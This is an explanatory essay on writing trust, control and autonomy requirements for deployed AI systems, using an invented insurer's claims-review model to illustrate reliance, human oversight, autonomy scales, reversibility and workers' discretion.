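# Trust, control and autonomy as design requirements for deployed AI systems

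## What it means to make trust, control and autonomy requirements

Trust is how far people believe what an AI system produces, control is how far they can direct or stop it, and autonomy is how far it acts without them. An organisation can leave all three to develop once the system is running, or it can treat them as design requirements by writing down beforehand what each should look like, building the system and the work around it to match, and checking the result. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is usually called the deployer, and it is responsible for writing most of these requirements, whoever built the model.

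The example used throughout is an invented insurer that receives 10,000 claims a month. A model reads each claim and proposes "pay" or "refuse". It is right 94% of the time, so it gets about 600 claims wrong each month. A person takes six minutes to review a claim, so reviewing every claim would take 1,000 hours of staff time a month.

The 94% figure leaves most of the office manager's decisions open. The manager must still decide whether any claims handler may overrule the model or only a team leader, whether the model may pay small claims by itself, and whether it may ever refuse one by itself. It also matters whether staff notice the model's errors or follow them, which can change the result by several points. Suppose that staff review all 10,000 claims. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch and correct, and the false-override rate is the share of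 its correct outputs that they wrongly change.

| What the reviewers do | Detection rate | False-override rate | Wrong decisions a month | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every proposal | 0% | 0% | 600 | 94.0% |
| Catch half the errors, leave right proposals alone | 50% | 0% | 300 | 97.0% |
| Catch half the errors, reverse 4% of right proposals | 50% | 4% | 676 | 93.2% |

The model and the 1,000 hours are the same in every row. If these staff would get 92% of claims right without the model, every row shows augmentation, meaning that people do better with the AI than alone. Only the middle row shows synergy, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone.

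### Requirements and metrics

A performance metric measures the model on some set of cases. A requirement is a condition that the whole system, including the people in it, must meet before anyone should accept it, and a fit criterion is the measurable condition that shows whether it does. For an office that uses a model to process claims, "the office rarely refuses a valid claim" is a requirement, and "a quarterly audit of 500 refused claims finds at most five that the office should have paid" would be a fit criterion for it. The office could meet the requirement by using a better model, reviewing claims more carefully, or never letting the model refuse a claim on its own. Requiring instead that "the model shall be 96% accurate" would rule out the cheaper options, and meeting that target would not show whether the office refused fewer valid claims.

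*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy in a given scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario. By this definition, nobody can judge whether the claims model is trustworthy until someone has written down the requirements, and the paper notes that many data-driven systems come with very little specification. The definition fits the claims office imperfectly, though. The users there are claims handlers, but a wrong refusal hurts a policyholder who never uses the system, so the requirements cannot come from users alone.

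The "whole arrangement" has an older name from research on coal mining, "socio-technical system". The term means the people, tasks, rules and technology that together produce a result, which the designer treats as one whole. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) studied pits in Durham, in the north of England, when output was falling although the machinery had improved. The mechanised longwall method had broken up the small groups in which miners used to organise their own work, and both safety and productivity had depended on those groups. They concluded that an employer has to design the technical and social sides together and subordinate neither to the other. In *Organizational Choice* (1963), Trist, Higgin and colleagues traced their practice of treating each production unit as a socio-technical system back to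 that study.

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute (the research body behind the mining studies), drew nine design principles from this work in 1976. *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*, a history of the field, highlights two that are relevant to writing requirements. The first is that people should be able to help design the jobs they will do. The second is that designers should specify only what is essential ("minimal critical specification"), so that later job-holders keep some options. Enid Mumford applied the approach to office computing, with a method in which future users helped design their own systems, and Chris Clegg revised the principles in 2000 for newer technology. For AI, *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a short list of things to record: who the stakeholders are, how each of them interacts with the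 AI, and under what rules. In the claims office, that list would include the policyholders and the rule about who may sign off a refusal.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research on trust in machines borrows from research on trust between colleagues. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. Two employees may cooperate without trusting each other because a manager would punish either of them for cheating.

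Two years later Parasuraman and Riley described three ways in which people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because it has raised too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Misuse and disuse are more plainly called over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, is one cause of over-reliance.

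Lee and See brought the two lines of work together in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Their examples include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

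Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves people's reliance for a given task. Trust is an attitude, and Duenser and Douglas (2023) stress in *Who to Trust, How and Why* that users have to grant it, which they may not do even when the system is good. Their review of 172 papers on responsible AI that discuss trust found that authors often blur the two terms.

Reliance is different again, because it is what people do. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain from beliefs to attitude to intention to behaviour, with each step also affected by other factors, such as workload, time and the operator's confidence in her own skill. A claims handler with forty files left at four o'clock may accept proposals she does not believe in. Many programmers likewise use AI assistants even though they distrust their accuracy. This is why Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need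 to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object to studies in which "trust" means the rate at which programmers accept generated code. Several of those studies have co-authors from companies that sell such tools.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness for the particular task at hand. Suppose that 7,400 of the monthly claims are for broken windscreens, where the model is right 99% of the time, and 2,600 are for water damage, where it is right 80% of the time. The average is still 94%, but water damage accounts for about 520 of the 594 errors. A handler whose trust tracks the average will trust the model too much on water damage and too little on windscreens. Lee and See call the missing quality specificity, meaning that trust should vary with the particular function and moment. A manager also can't infer how much staff trust the model from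 its accuracy alone. Lee and See collected estimates of the reliability below which trust falls quickly, and these range from 90% down to 60% and seem to depend heavily on the system and its setting.

### Whose control, and whose autonomy

User control is the ability of the person using a system to direct, change, refuse or stop what it does. In the office, this person is the handler working on a single file. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor a system and giving them the power to intervene, in order to reduce harm. Some laws require it. A team leader exercises oversight when she reviews the month's refusals, notices that refusals of storm claims have doubled, and switches the model off for those claims. A handler would have been unlikely to see that pattern from single files, but the monthly review comes too late for a claimant who was refused early in the month. One person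 can do both jobs, but a specification that asks only for "human control" lets the builder provide either user control or oversight.

System autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without human involvement. Designers grade it on a scale of autonomy levels, each specifying who plans, decides, approves and monitors. In an office that handles cases, autonomy is measured by the automation rate, which is the share of cases completed without human review. The handover threshold is the level of model confidence or risk at which a case goes to a person.

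The autonomy of the people who work with a system is separate from the autonomy of the system itself. Trist and Bamforth described "responsible autonomy" in mining groups that regulated their own work. In the composite teams of the later Durham research, every miner could do several jobs, and the men exchanged shifts and split one pay note equally. An insurer might let the model settle routine claims and let handlers decide how to investigate the rest, which gives both the system and the staff more autonomy. Or it might have a person confirm every claim and require each handler to confirm ten an hour, which leaves the automation rate at zero and the handlers with almost nothing to decide.

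### Why "users shall trust the system" is a bad requirement

Persuasion can satisfy a requirement that users trust a system. Lee and See review evidence that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as quick responses, a street address and photographs of the organisation. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. Pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

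A supplier who has to deliver trust to the claims office can therefore do so without improving the model. He can make the screen faster and tidier, add a portrait of a friendly actuary, and change "perhaps refuse" to "refuse". Trust scores may well go up, but the model still makes 600 errors a month and the handlers probably catch fewer of them than before, so the office's decisions get worse even though it has met its requirement. Explanations, which many authors recommend for building trust, can have the same problem. Duenser and Douglas warn that an explanation written to foster trust may steer users towards a preferred belief. A questionnaire score also gives the designer little to act on. Benk and colleagues ask what a 5 on a seven-point trust scale means, how it differs from a 6, and what anyone should build differently as a result.

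Lee and See advise, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." For the claims office, that could become a requirement that reviewers correct the model's proposal at least 70% of the time when it is wrong and change it at most 1% of the time when it is right. If staff reviewed everything and only just met both limits, they would miss 180 of the model's errors and add 94 of their own, for 274 wrong decisions instead of 600. Persuading staff to follow the model in general tends to lower the detection rate, and persuading them to doubt it tends to raise the false-override rate, so blanket persuasion does not help. Both limits are needed because reviewers could easily meet the first alone by always disagreeing with the model, or the second alone by always agreeing.

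### Can trust be a requirement at all?

Some critics would say that the repair misses the point, because trust is a moral relationship, which nobody can engineer into a product. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) make this case against frameworks such as the European Commission's "Trustworthy AI", which treat trust as something to design for, measure and certify. They draw on relational ethics and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships with others make someone a person. On their account, trusting means entering a relationship that carries duties of honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect. A machine has no such duties, so calling it trustworthy can obscure the people who do have them. They add that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust an AI system, whatever standards it complies with, and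 that designers should not treat this distrust as a fault to correct.

Some philosophical work supports at least part of this. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to cases where the truster perceives the other party as acting with volition. Baltes and colleagues recount that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the Commission's guidelines, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and a vehicle for ethics washing. They also describe a view on which trust excludes monitoring, because if I check everything you do, you can disappoint me but not betray me. This view is awkward for a specification, since every log and review the office adds in the name of trust would leave less room for it.

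One reply defends the word. Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust the supplier who stands behind it, and other philosophers have adapted theories of trust to cover AI directly. I̶t̶ 

is possible to leave that dispute open, though, because the two-part requirement above does not contain the word "trust". It concerns what reviewers do with right and wrong proposals, and an office can observe that by giving them claims whose correct answer it already knows. Whether their state of mind deserves the name of trust makes no difference to the count.

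The critics are still right that "trusted" does not belong in a specification as a property that a vendor certifies, and that no figure about handlers can settle whether the insurer deals honestly with its policyholders. The office can specify its conduct towards them: it gives reasons for a refusal, names a person who answers for it, and hears appeals. Policyholders can then decide for themselves whether to trust the insurer. Amugongo and colleagues want communities involved throughout development, and they are not against method, since they set out practical steps for fitting this involvement into ordinary software work.

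### How the three depend on each other

Suppose the office raises its automation rate from zero to 70%, and its reviewers catch half of the errors and change no correct proposals. Review time falls from 1,000 hours to 300. The model settles 7,000 claims alone, and if its errors are spread evenly, 420 of those decisions are wrong and go out unreviewed. Reviewers catch 90 of the 180 errors in the remaining 3,000 claims, so wrong decisions rise from 300 to 510 in total. The real figure should be lower, because a sensible office would keep the doubtful claims for people. Handlers can no longer refuse the model's proposals on the 7,000 automated claims, but the team leader can still stop the model or reverse a decision afterwards.

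Misplaced trust also does more harm. A handler used to decide whether to trust the model, and could be wrong about only one claim at a time. Now whoever sets the handover threshold makes that decision for every claim the model settles alone. If the threshold was based on last year's test and the model's accuracy on those claims has since fallen to 90%, the office sends out 700 wrong decisions a month instead of the expected 420, and no handler is in a position to notice. Mayer and colleagues observed something similar in self-directed work teams, where trust has to replace supervision once managers can no longer watch the work directly.

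Control in turn depends on trust. A handler who is convinced that the model is always right has no reason to reverse its decisions, even with a button for doing so. The experiments that Lee and See review suggest that people most easily come to trust a system this much when it is reliable and they are busy. People who had to monitor reliable automation alongside other tasks, including experienced pilots, missed many of its failures, while people with nothing else to do detected almost all of them. In one flight simulation, returning the engine display to manual monitoring for ten minutes substantially improved participants' detection of later failures. Monitoring an engine display is very different from handling insurance claims, so the ten-minute figure should not be copied, but the result gives the office a reason to keep sending handlers some claims that the model could have settled alone.

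## Finding out what users, workers and affected people need

Handlers might welcome a share of the claims that the model could settle alone, or they might see them as a pointless test of their attention. The office manager cannot know without asking, and the same is true of most things she would want to put in a specification. Requirements engineers call this work elicitation. In the claims office it could go in five steps:

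1. List every group that uses the system, oversees it, answers for it or has to live with its decisions.
2. Watch people do the task as they really do it, shortcuts included.
3. Ask each group what it needs, separately and by more than one method.
4. Write down where those needs conflict.
5. Name a person to settle each conflict, and keep a record of the reasons.

The handlers use the model, team leaders oversee it, managers are responsible for its cost, and policyholders are affected by its decisions. A union or works council should also be consulted, because a handler who fears for her job may not tell her manager that she ignores the model. Policyholders who were wrongly refused but never complained are the hardest to find, because they don't appear in the complaints files.

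People in the same organisation can also mean different things by "trust". Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people in defence and security about automated systems. Less senior people, mostly in land forces, tended to describe trust as handing over completely, much as they had learned to act on orders. Pilots trusted a system only as far as they could control it themselves. Technical and intelligence staff wanted to keep testing it. Ten interviews can't show how common each view is, and one army major gave two kinds of answer. But a designer who had spoken only to the soldiers might have left out a manual override, which the pilots' answers would have led them to include.

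### What each method finds and misses

Watching a handler work for a morning will reveal habits she would never mention, such as ringing a garage before she reads the model's proposal. It won't reveal her reasons or what she does after a flood, and she may keep to the rules more closely while someone is watching. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) combined observation with questions, visiting 16 American workers at their workplaces, where each demonstrated the AI system and talked about it. One crew member at a multinational chain explained that staff follow the scheduling system for a while after an inspection and then go back to doing what they like, which the written procedure would not show.

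Interviews and workshops draw different information from the same people. Drobotowicz, Kauppinen and Kujala (2021), in *Trustworthy AI Services in the Public Sector*, asked residents of Finland about four fictional public services that use AI, first in 21 interviews and then in a workshop with eight people. In the interviews, people felt safer and gave more detail, but they mostly reacted to what the researchers presented. In the workshop, they were more inventive and raised needs they had not thought of alone. Interviewees may misunderstand a question or not be fully truthful. Workshops tend to attract people who are comfortable in that setting. All eight workshop participants had degrees and none was older than 38, while the interviewees were aged up to 67.

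A goal model is a diagram of what each group wants, what it depends on other groups for, and which goals help or hinder each other. Drawing one for the claims office would quickly show that settling claims fast makes it harder to catch fraud, and perhaps that nobody has the job of telling policyholders why the office refused their claims. But the diagram can only contain what somebody has already told the analyst, and it doesn't show how strongly people feel.

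Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, starts from values such as privacy, fairness and autonomy. The designer identifies which values are at stake, studies how the people concerned understand them, and examines how particular technical features support or damage them. The method explicitly includes indirect stakeholders, people whom a system affects but who never use it, so it would involve the policyholder from the start. However, the designer's own list of values can displace what people would have said unprompted, and the method offers no rule for choosing when two values conflict.

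### Eight heuristics as a checklist

Whatever method analysts use, a checklist can help them avoid missing something important. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) describes how Herrmann, Jahnke and Nolte developed eight socio-technical heuristics, or rules of thumb. They extracted 173 items from 17 papers on socio-technical design and five neighbouring fields (human-computer interaction, computer-supported cooperative work, process design, privacy and job design) and sorted them into 13 categories. They then tried to assign to those categories 306 problems from 13 real cases in settings such as hospitals, factories and schools. They looked for problems that fitted no category and categories that overlapped, and revised the categories into the eight heuristics.

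| Heuristic | A question for the claims office |
|---|---|
| Visibility of the work and feedback on its success | Can a handler see what the model did with a claim, and learn later whether the decision held? |
| Flexibility in handling tasks | Can she choose when to look at the model's proposal? |
| Support for communication | Can she easily talk to a colleague about an odd claim? |
| Purposeful exchange of information | Does the file hold what the decision needs, and no private details beyond that? |
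| Balance of effort and benefit | Do handlers who correct the model get anything back for the trouble? |
| Compatibility of demands, skills and features | Do handlers have the training for the claims that still reach them? |
| Efficient allocation of tasks towards whole goals | Does anyone still follow a claim from start to finish? |
| Supportive technology and resources | Can the office quickly undo a mistaken refusal? |

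Only one of the 13 cases involved AI. To update the list, Herrmann searched for guidelines on human-centred AI, narrowed 795 hits to 13 papers and found five more in their reference lists. He drew 44 aspects from these 18 papers and used them to revise the text of the heuristics. The additions therefore rest on recommendations in guidelines. The original eight heuristics deserve somewhat more confidence because they had to account for problems that had actually happened.

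Visibility received over 20% of the problem assignments, more than any other heuristic. It requires that people can follow the state of the work as far as they need to and privacy allows. They must also be able to find out why a result came about, what data the model was trained on, and which parts of a colleague's contribution came from AI. They should also get regular feedback on their own work. Herrmann expects people as well as software to provide explanations, so a user who doesn't understand an output should be able to ask an analyst or a developer.

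In the claims office, the screen would show how often the model is right on each type of claim (99% on windscreens, 80% on water damage) and mark any notes the model drafted. When an appeal reversed a refusal, the office would tell the handler who had approved the refusal. A named analyst would take questions. The office would also have to decide in advance who may see the log of overrides, because a team leader could use it to rank handlers by how often they disagree with the model.

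Flexibility means that people can vary their tools, timing and order of work, decide at which step the AI contributes, help develop the system further, and intervene in automated processes. Herrmann warns that stopping a process completely can be risky, especially if some of the people involved don't know about it, and prefers temporary interruptions with limited effects. For example, an insurance claims handler could read a water-damage file before opening the AI's proposal, and a team leader could suspend the model for storm claims for a week while it continued to process windscreen claims. Handlers may vary how they investigate but not what the policy covers, because two policyholders with the same cover and the same burst pipe should get the same answer whoever handles the claim.

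### Who may change the settings

Evidence from video surveillance suggests that users don't want every handler to be able to adjust the model. *Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, March 2026) used focus groups and interviews from universities, police forces, detention facilities and shops. It divided what people said into 269 single-idea statements and sorted these into requirements, perceptions, concerns and constraints. Participants valued the systems mainly for help with decisions, such as how many staff to put on a shift. The more useful they expected a system to be, the more they worried about its errors, because a false alarm could bring legal trouble.

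They wanted to know how the system worked and why it raised an alert, but they did not want everyone to have access to its settings. Designated people should control the core configuration, and ordinary users should interpret and review the output. Under this role-based control, every handler in the claims office could see the handover threshold, but only a named team leader could change it. Handlers would still have full control of the individual files they work on, but one who lowered the threshold to get through a busy afternoon would change how thousands of claims are treated.

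Mafi and colleagues report 269 statements but not the number of participants, so a few talkative people could have made many of them. The groups they name are security staff, local business owners and law enforcement professionals, and don't include the shoppers, students and detainees whom the cameras film.

The paper also describes a working detection system. It selects clips of five to ten seconds for a user to confirm or reject, and the answers are used for further training. Once one user has answered, the clip disappears from everyone else's queue, so one person's mistake can put a wrong label into the training data. To reduce false alarms, the software smooths its frame-by-frame predictions over neighbouring frames and merges them into events. An alert counts as correct if the time it shares with a real event is more than half of the total time the two cover together.

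Mafi and colleagues tested this on a public set of shoplifting videos with 40 real events. The system found 30 events (75%) and missed 10. It also raised 11 false alarms, so 73% of its 41 alerts were correct. With only 40 events, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share found runs from about 60% to 86%, which accounts for chance but not for differences between these videos and footage from another shop. The test can show that the software works to some degree and that more than a quarter of its alerts would waste a reviewer's time. No reviewers took part, so the test can't support the abstract's claim that the experiment demonstrates effects on human oversight and workload.

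The paper goes on to propose four metrics for judging such systems:

- Accuracy, as the false-positive and false-negative rates.
- Latency, as the time between an alert and the action that someone records in response.
- Adaptation time, as the time from deployment until the system is a settled part of the work, which a survey would estimate.
- Trust, as the score on an established questionnaire.

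The test gives only a false-negative rate, which was 25%. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require counting the times when nothing happened and the system correctly raised no alert. Mafi and colleagues did not measure the other three. Latency looks the most useful for the claims office, which could time how long a team leader takes to act after a handler reports a run of bad refusals. A trust score would have the problem that Benk and colleagues describe, since a designer couldn't learn from it what to change.

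### What workers want automated

The largest survey of what workers want from AI, Stanford's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks, even after the survey prompted them to think about losing their jobs and whether they enjoyed the task. In arts, design and media, it was above the midpoint for only 17.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

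Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI does the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input. At H3 the two are equal partners. At H4 the AI needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. Workers chose H3 most often in 47 of the 104 occupations, and on 47.5% of tasks they chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary.

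The survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues read the answers as the level of involvement workers desire. A claims handler who answers H4 may want to keep a say, or she may doubt that the model is good enough. A better model would settle her doubts without giving her any more say, so the office should ask separately whether she wants a say and whether she thinks the model is good enough.

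In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked more of these questions separately. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, each of whom judged nine scenarios from different parts of life. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of all answers and 11.1% of answers about work. After controlling for other factors such as trust in the AI, how much collaboration people thought a task required did not predict how much of it they wanted automated. Many were happy for an AI to do most of the work if they made the final decision. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". Only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly reserved review or a final decision for a person, although others may have assumed this.

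In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks on a scale adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". The more pointless a task felt to workers, the more they wanted an AI to do it and the less human involvement they thought it needed. Processing loan applications, which is similar to processing claims, was among the tasks rated pointless. But as Ghia and colleagues point out, a task that feels pointless to a worker can still matter to someone else. For example, claims handlers may hate typing out the reasons for a refusal, but policyholders need those reasons to appeal.

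Developers also cannot guess what workers want. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 197 developers with those of what appears to be the same sample of workers. The developers aimed for polite, strict and imaginative systems, whereas the workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. The tasks most exposed to AI also tended to be those workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom, so an office that automates whatever is technically easiest may take away the parts of the job that people like.

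These surveys record what people say, which may differ from what they do. In the Stanford data, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude around the start of 2025. Shao and colleagues see this as unmet demand, but it is equally possible that people who say they want automation don't end up using it. Workers may also hide their views for fear of surveillance or losing their jobs. Wishes may change with experience. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, though perhaps they had tried AI because they already wanted automation. The claims office could give a few handlers a prototype for two weeks, record when they open, follow or ignore its proposals, and then ask them again what they want.

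### The worker's discretion as a requirement

A handler can lose the freedom to decide how to do her job without anyone having chosen to take it away. Lee and colleagues found that the AI systems in their 16 interviews had three roles. In hospitals the AI was an assistant, and doctors made the final decision. In banks it was an arbiter that approved or denied loans, and staff had to explain the result to customers. In scheduling, hiring and similar work it was in effect a manager, because staff had to justify any departure from its output.

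The bank staff faced the same problem that claims handlers would face if the model refused claims by itself. Customers asked them why the system had turned them down, and they often didn't know. One loan officer could only apologise when the system approved one applicant and denied another in a very similar situation. Others knew of bankruptcies that followed medical costs or natural disasters, but had little way to add such facts to the case. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for decisions the AI now makes.

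Where an AI acted as manager, crew members wondered why the same colleague always got the same station, and had no way to find out or object. They also missed talking to managers and to each other. A recruiting director said of the AI's recommendations that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A supply chain analyst, by contrast, complained that people who ignored the system's output made things worse for everyone else. Both views are reasonable given each person's role. Someone who gathered requirements only from managers would record that staff must follow the schedule, but would miss that staff need to see and challenge the rule behind it.

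Sixteen interviews are a small sample, and each role coincided with one kind of work, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the role and how much to banking or medicine. There is related evidence from other workplaces. Lee and colleagues cite research on warehouse workers who subvert their metrics while appearing to comply. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) cites research in which hospitality staff devised their own changes to a room-assignment algorithm to address workload and control. It also notes that a faster task does not necessarily give workers more time or autonomy. If the model cut two minutes from each review, the claims office would save about 333 hours a month, but management could use all of that time to raise quotas.

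The specification should therefore cover handlers' discretion as well as speed and accuracy. The office might require that reversing a proposal takes no more justification than accepting it. It might also require that any handler who has to explain a refusal can see the reasons, add missing facts and send the claim back for a new decision. Handlers will need time and authority to use these rights, and some practice at deciding claims themselves to keep the skill.

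### People whom the system decides about

Policyholders are the easiest group to leave out because they don't work in the office. Herrmann concedes that socio-technical methods concentrate on people inside the system and underestimate the importance of fairness to those outside it. An office could therefore do well on all eight heuristics and still treat claimants badly.

The Finnish study gives some idea of what they might ask for. Some participants wanted a person to make the decision in a fictional service that looked for social insurance fraud, using the AI's findings. Across the four fictional services, people asked where the data came from, which criteria were used, what explained the result and who was accountable. Workshop participants wanted the option of human review. Drobotowicz and colleagues turned these concerns into 27 questions that a service should be able to answer, and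 the claims office could use them almost unchanged.

Every participant wanted more transparency, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had deliberately left information out of the examples to make people notice what was missing. Few participants raised bias, probably because few knew about it. The office should therefore ask policyholders about their experiences, including those who never appealed, and leave specialists to check whether refusals affect some groups more than others.

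### Settling the conflicts

By now the office manager has a list of needs that can't all be met. Handlers want to stop typing out reasons, but policyholders need those reasons to appeal. Managers want the model to refuse simple claims on its own, but handlers don't want to defend refusals they had no part in. Team leaders want to see who overrides the model, which the works council regards as surveillance.

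Averaging these positions would suit nobody, so someone has to decide each question. Team leaders and handlers can settle between themselves how a handler orders her work. The works council should take part in any decision about monitoring staff. Where the law gives policyholders a right, such as a right to an explanation, the office cannot bargain over it. A manager whose targets cover only cost should not decide whether the model may refuse claims on its own, because she would gain from the saving and never hear from the people harmed by it. An executive who answers for complaints as well as costs could decide this, after reading written objections from handlers and policyholders.

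## Choosing how much the system may do on its own

An executive deciding whether the model may refuse claims needs more precise options than "yes", "no" and "with human involvement". Researchers have written scales of autonomy levels since the 1970s to provide that precision. The scales measure different things, so level 4 on one can differ greatly from level 4 on another.

### Three scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remote-controlled vehicles that search the seabed and handle objects there. Their ten levels, roughly as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in 2000, are:

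1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
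10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale combines who decides with how much the system tells the person. The claims model works at level 5 as long as a handler confirms every decision. At level 6, a refusal would go out at five o'clock unless a handler objected first. Some steps matter little in this office. Levels 2 and 3 are almost the same when the only options are "pay" and "refuse", and only the reporting changes between levels 7 and 9. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes Sheridan's later surprise that people had taken the level descriptions so seriously.

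One number also can't describe a system that does several jobs. In the same 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the claims office, the functions would be reading the documents, working out what the damage was and whether the policy covers it, choosing "pay" or "refuse", and sending the money or the letter. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge a degree of automation mainly by its effect on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. The automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors were secondary criteria.

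Some experimental evidence supports treating the functions separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with a fast-changing control task. Automating the choice between options lowered people's workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but barely improved performance. When people and the machine generated the options together, they did worse than either did alone. A designer therefore can't assume that sharing a function between a person and a machine is a safe compromise.

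Most recent work on AI agents uses a scale based on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles and lists the controls each one must have.

| User's role | What the agent does | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps when asked, and leaves the planning to the user | Planning the work; starting or approving each action |
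| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, who can edit anything | Taking over and handing back; a shared view of progress |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond "approve" or "reject" |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | A request for approval at those actions; a say in what triggers it |
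| 5. Observer | Does everything, and keeps a log | An emergency off switch |

Each increase in the agent's autonomy takes away a different kind of control from the user. A user who acts as a collaborator can take over the work at any moment and finish it herself. A consultant may only be able to pause the agent and request changes. An observer can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't redirect it.

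An office that copies these definitions into a specification should replace "user" with "claims handler". Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent. Under that definition, a requirement that "the user approves each refusal" would allow one model to approve another's refusals.

### Reach and reversibility

All three scales leave out how much damage a system could do. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for a system's capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends largely on its tools. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. One that can use many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

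*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines a separate five-level scale for agency. At the first level, the system only works on text that someone gives it. The second level adds safe local tools, the third adds read-only access to outside sources, and the fourth adds the ability to write drafts and pending records that people can easily undo. At the fifth, the system can make payments, final submissions and other changes that are hard to reverse.

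According to Safin and Balta, whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. If a handler approves a bank transfer to the wrong account, the money is as hard to recover as if the model had sent it alone. Approval may make the mistake less likely, but to reduce the harm it does, the office has to change the action. One way, which they call "write staging", is to have the system write to a draft or pending record that takes effect only when a later step confirms it. Another is "tool fencing", where the tool itself rejects certain requests. For example, a payment tool with a £400 limit won't send more than that, whatever the model requests.

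Safin and Balta argue that a designer has to set autonomy and agency together. The more a system does without people, the fewer chances they have to correct it, so the less it should be able to reach. Safin and Balta illustrate this with curves of equally acceptable combinations, which they have not measured.

One of Safin and Balta's two examples shows how much depends on whether an action is rated reversible. A public body used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. At first, staff could check every item before it went out. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped that check and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta rate the emails as reversible, partly because a human recipient would notice a misdirected one. That is reasonable for a receipt, but if the document contains someone's medical history, forwarding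 it to the right unit doesn't undo the disclosure to the wrong person.

### What a system can do and what it may do

Human organisations separate ability from authority: a new employee may be able to sign a contract but not be allowed to. With AI systems, a good test result often becomes an argument for more autonomy. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work at ExxonMobil, apply the human principle to AI at the company. They rate what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. The five permission levels are "hands on" (a person calls the system for each task), "instructions on" (it only advises), "eyes on" (it acts under supervision), "mind on" (people set goals and limits) and "mind off" (people only set policy). They object that other scales, such as the car industry's levels of driving automation,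 combine capability and permission in one progression.

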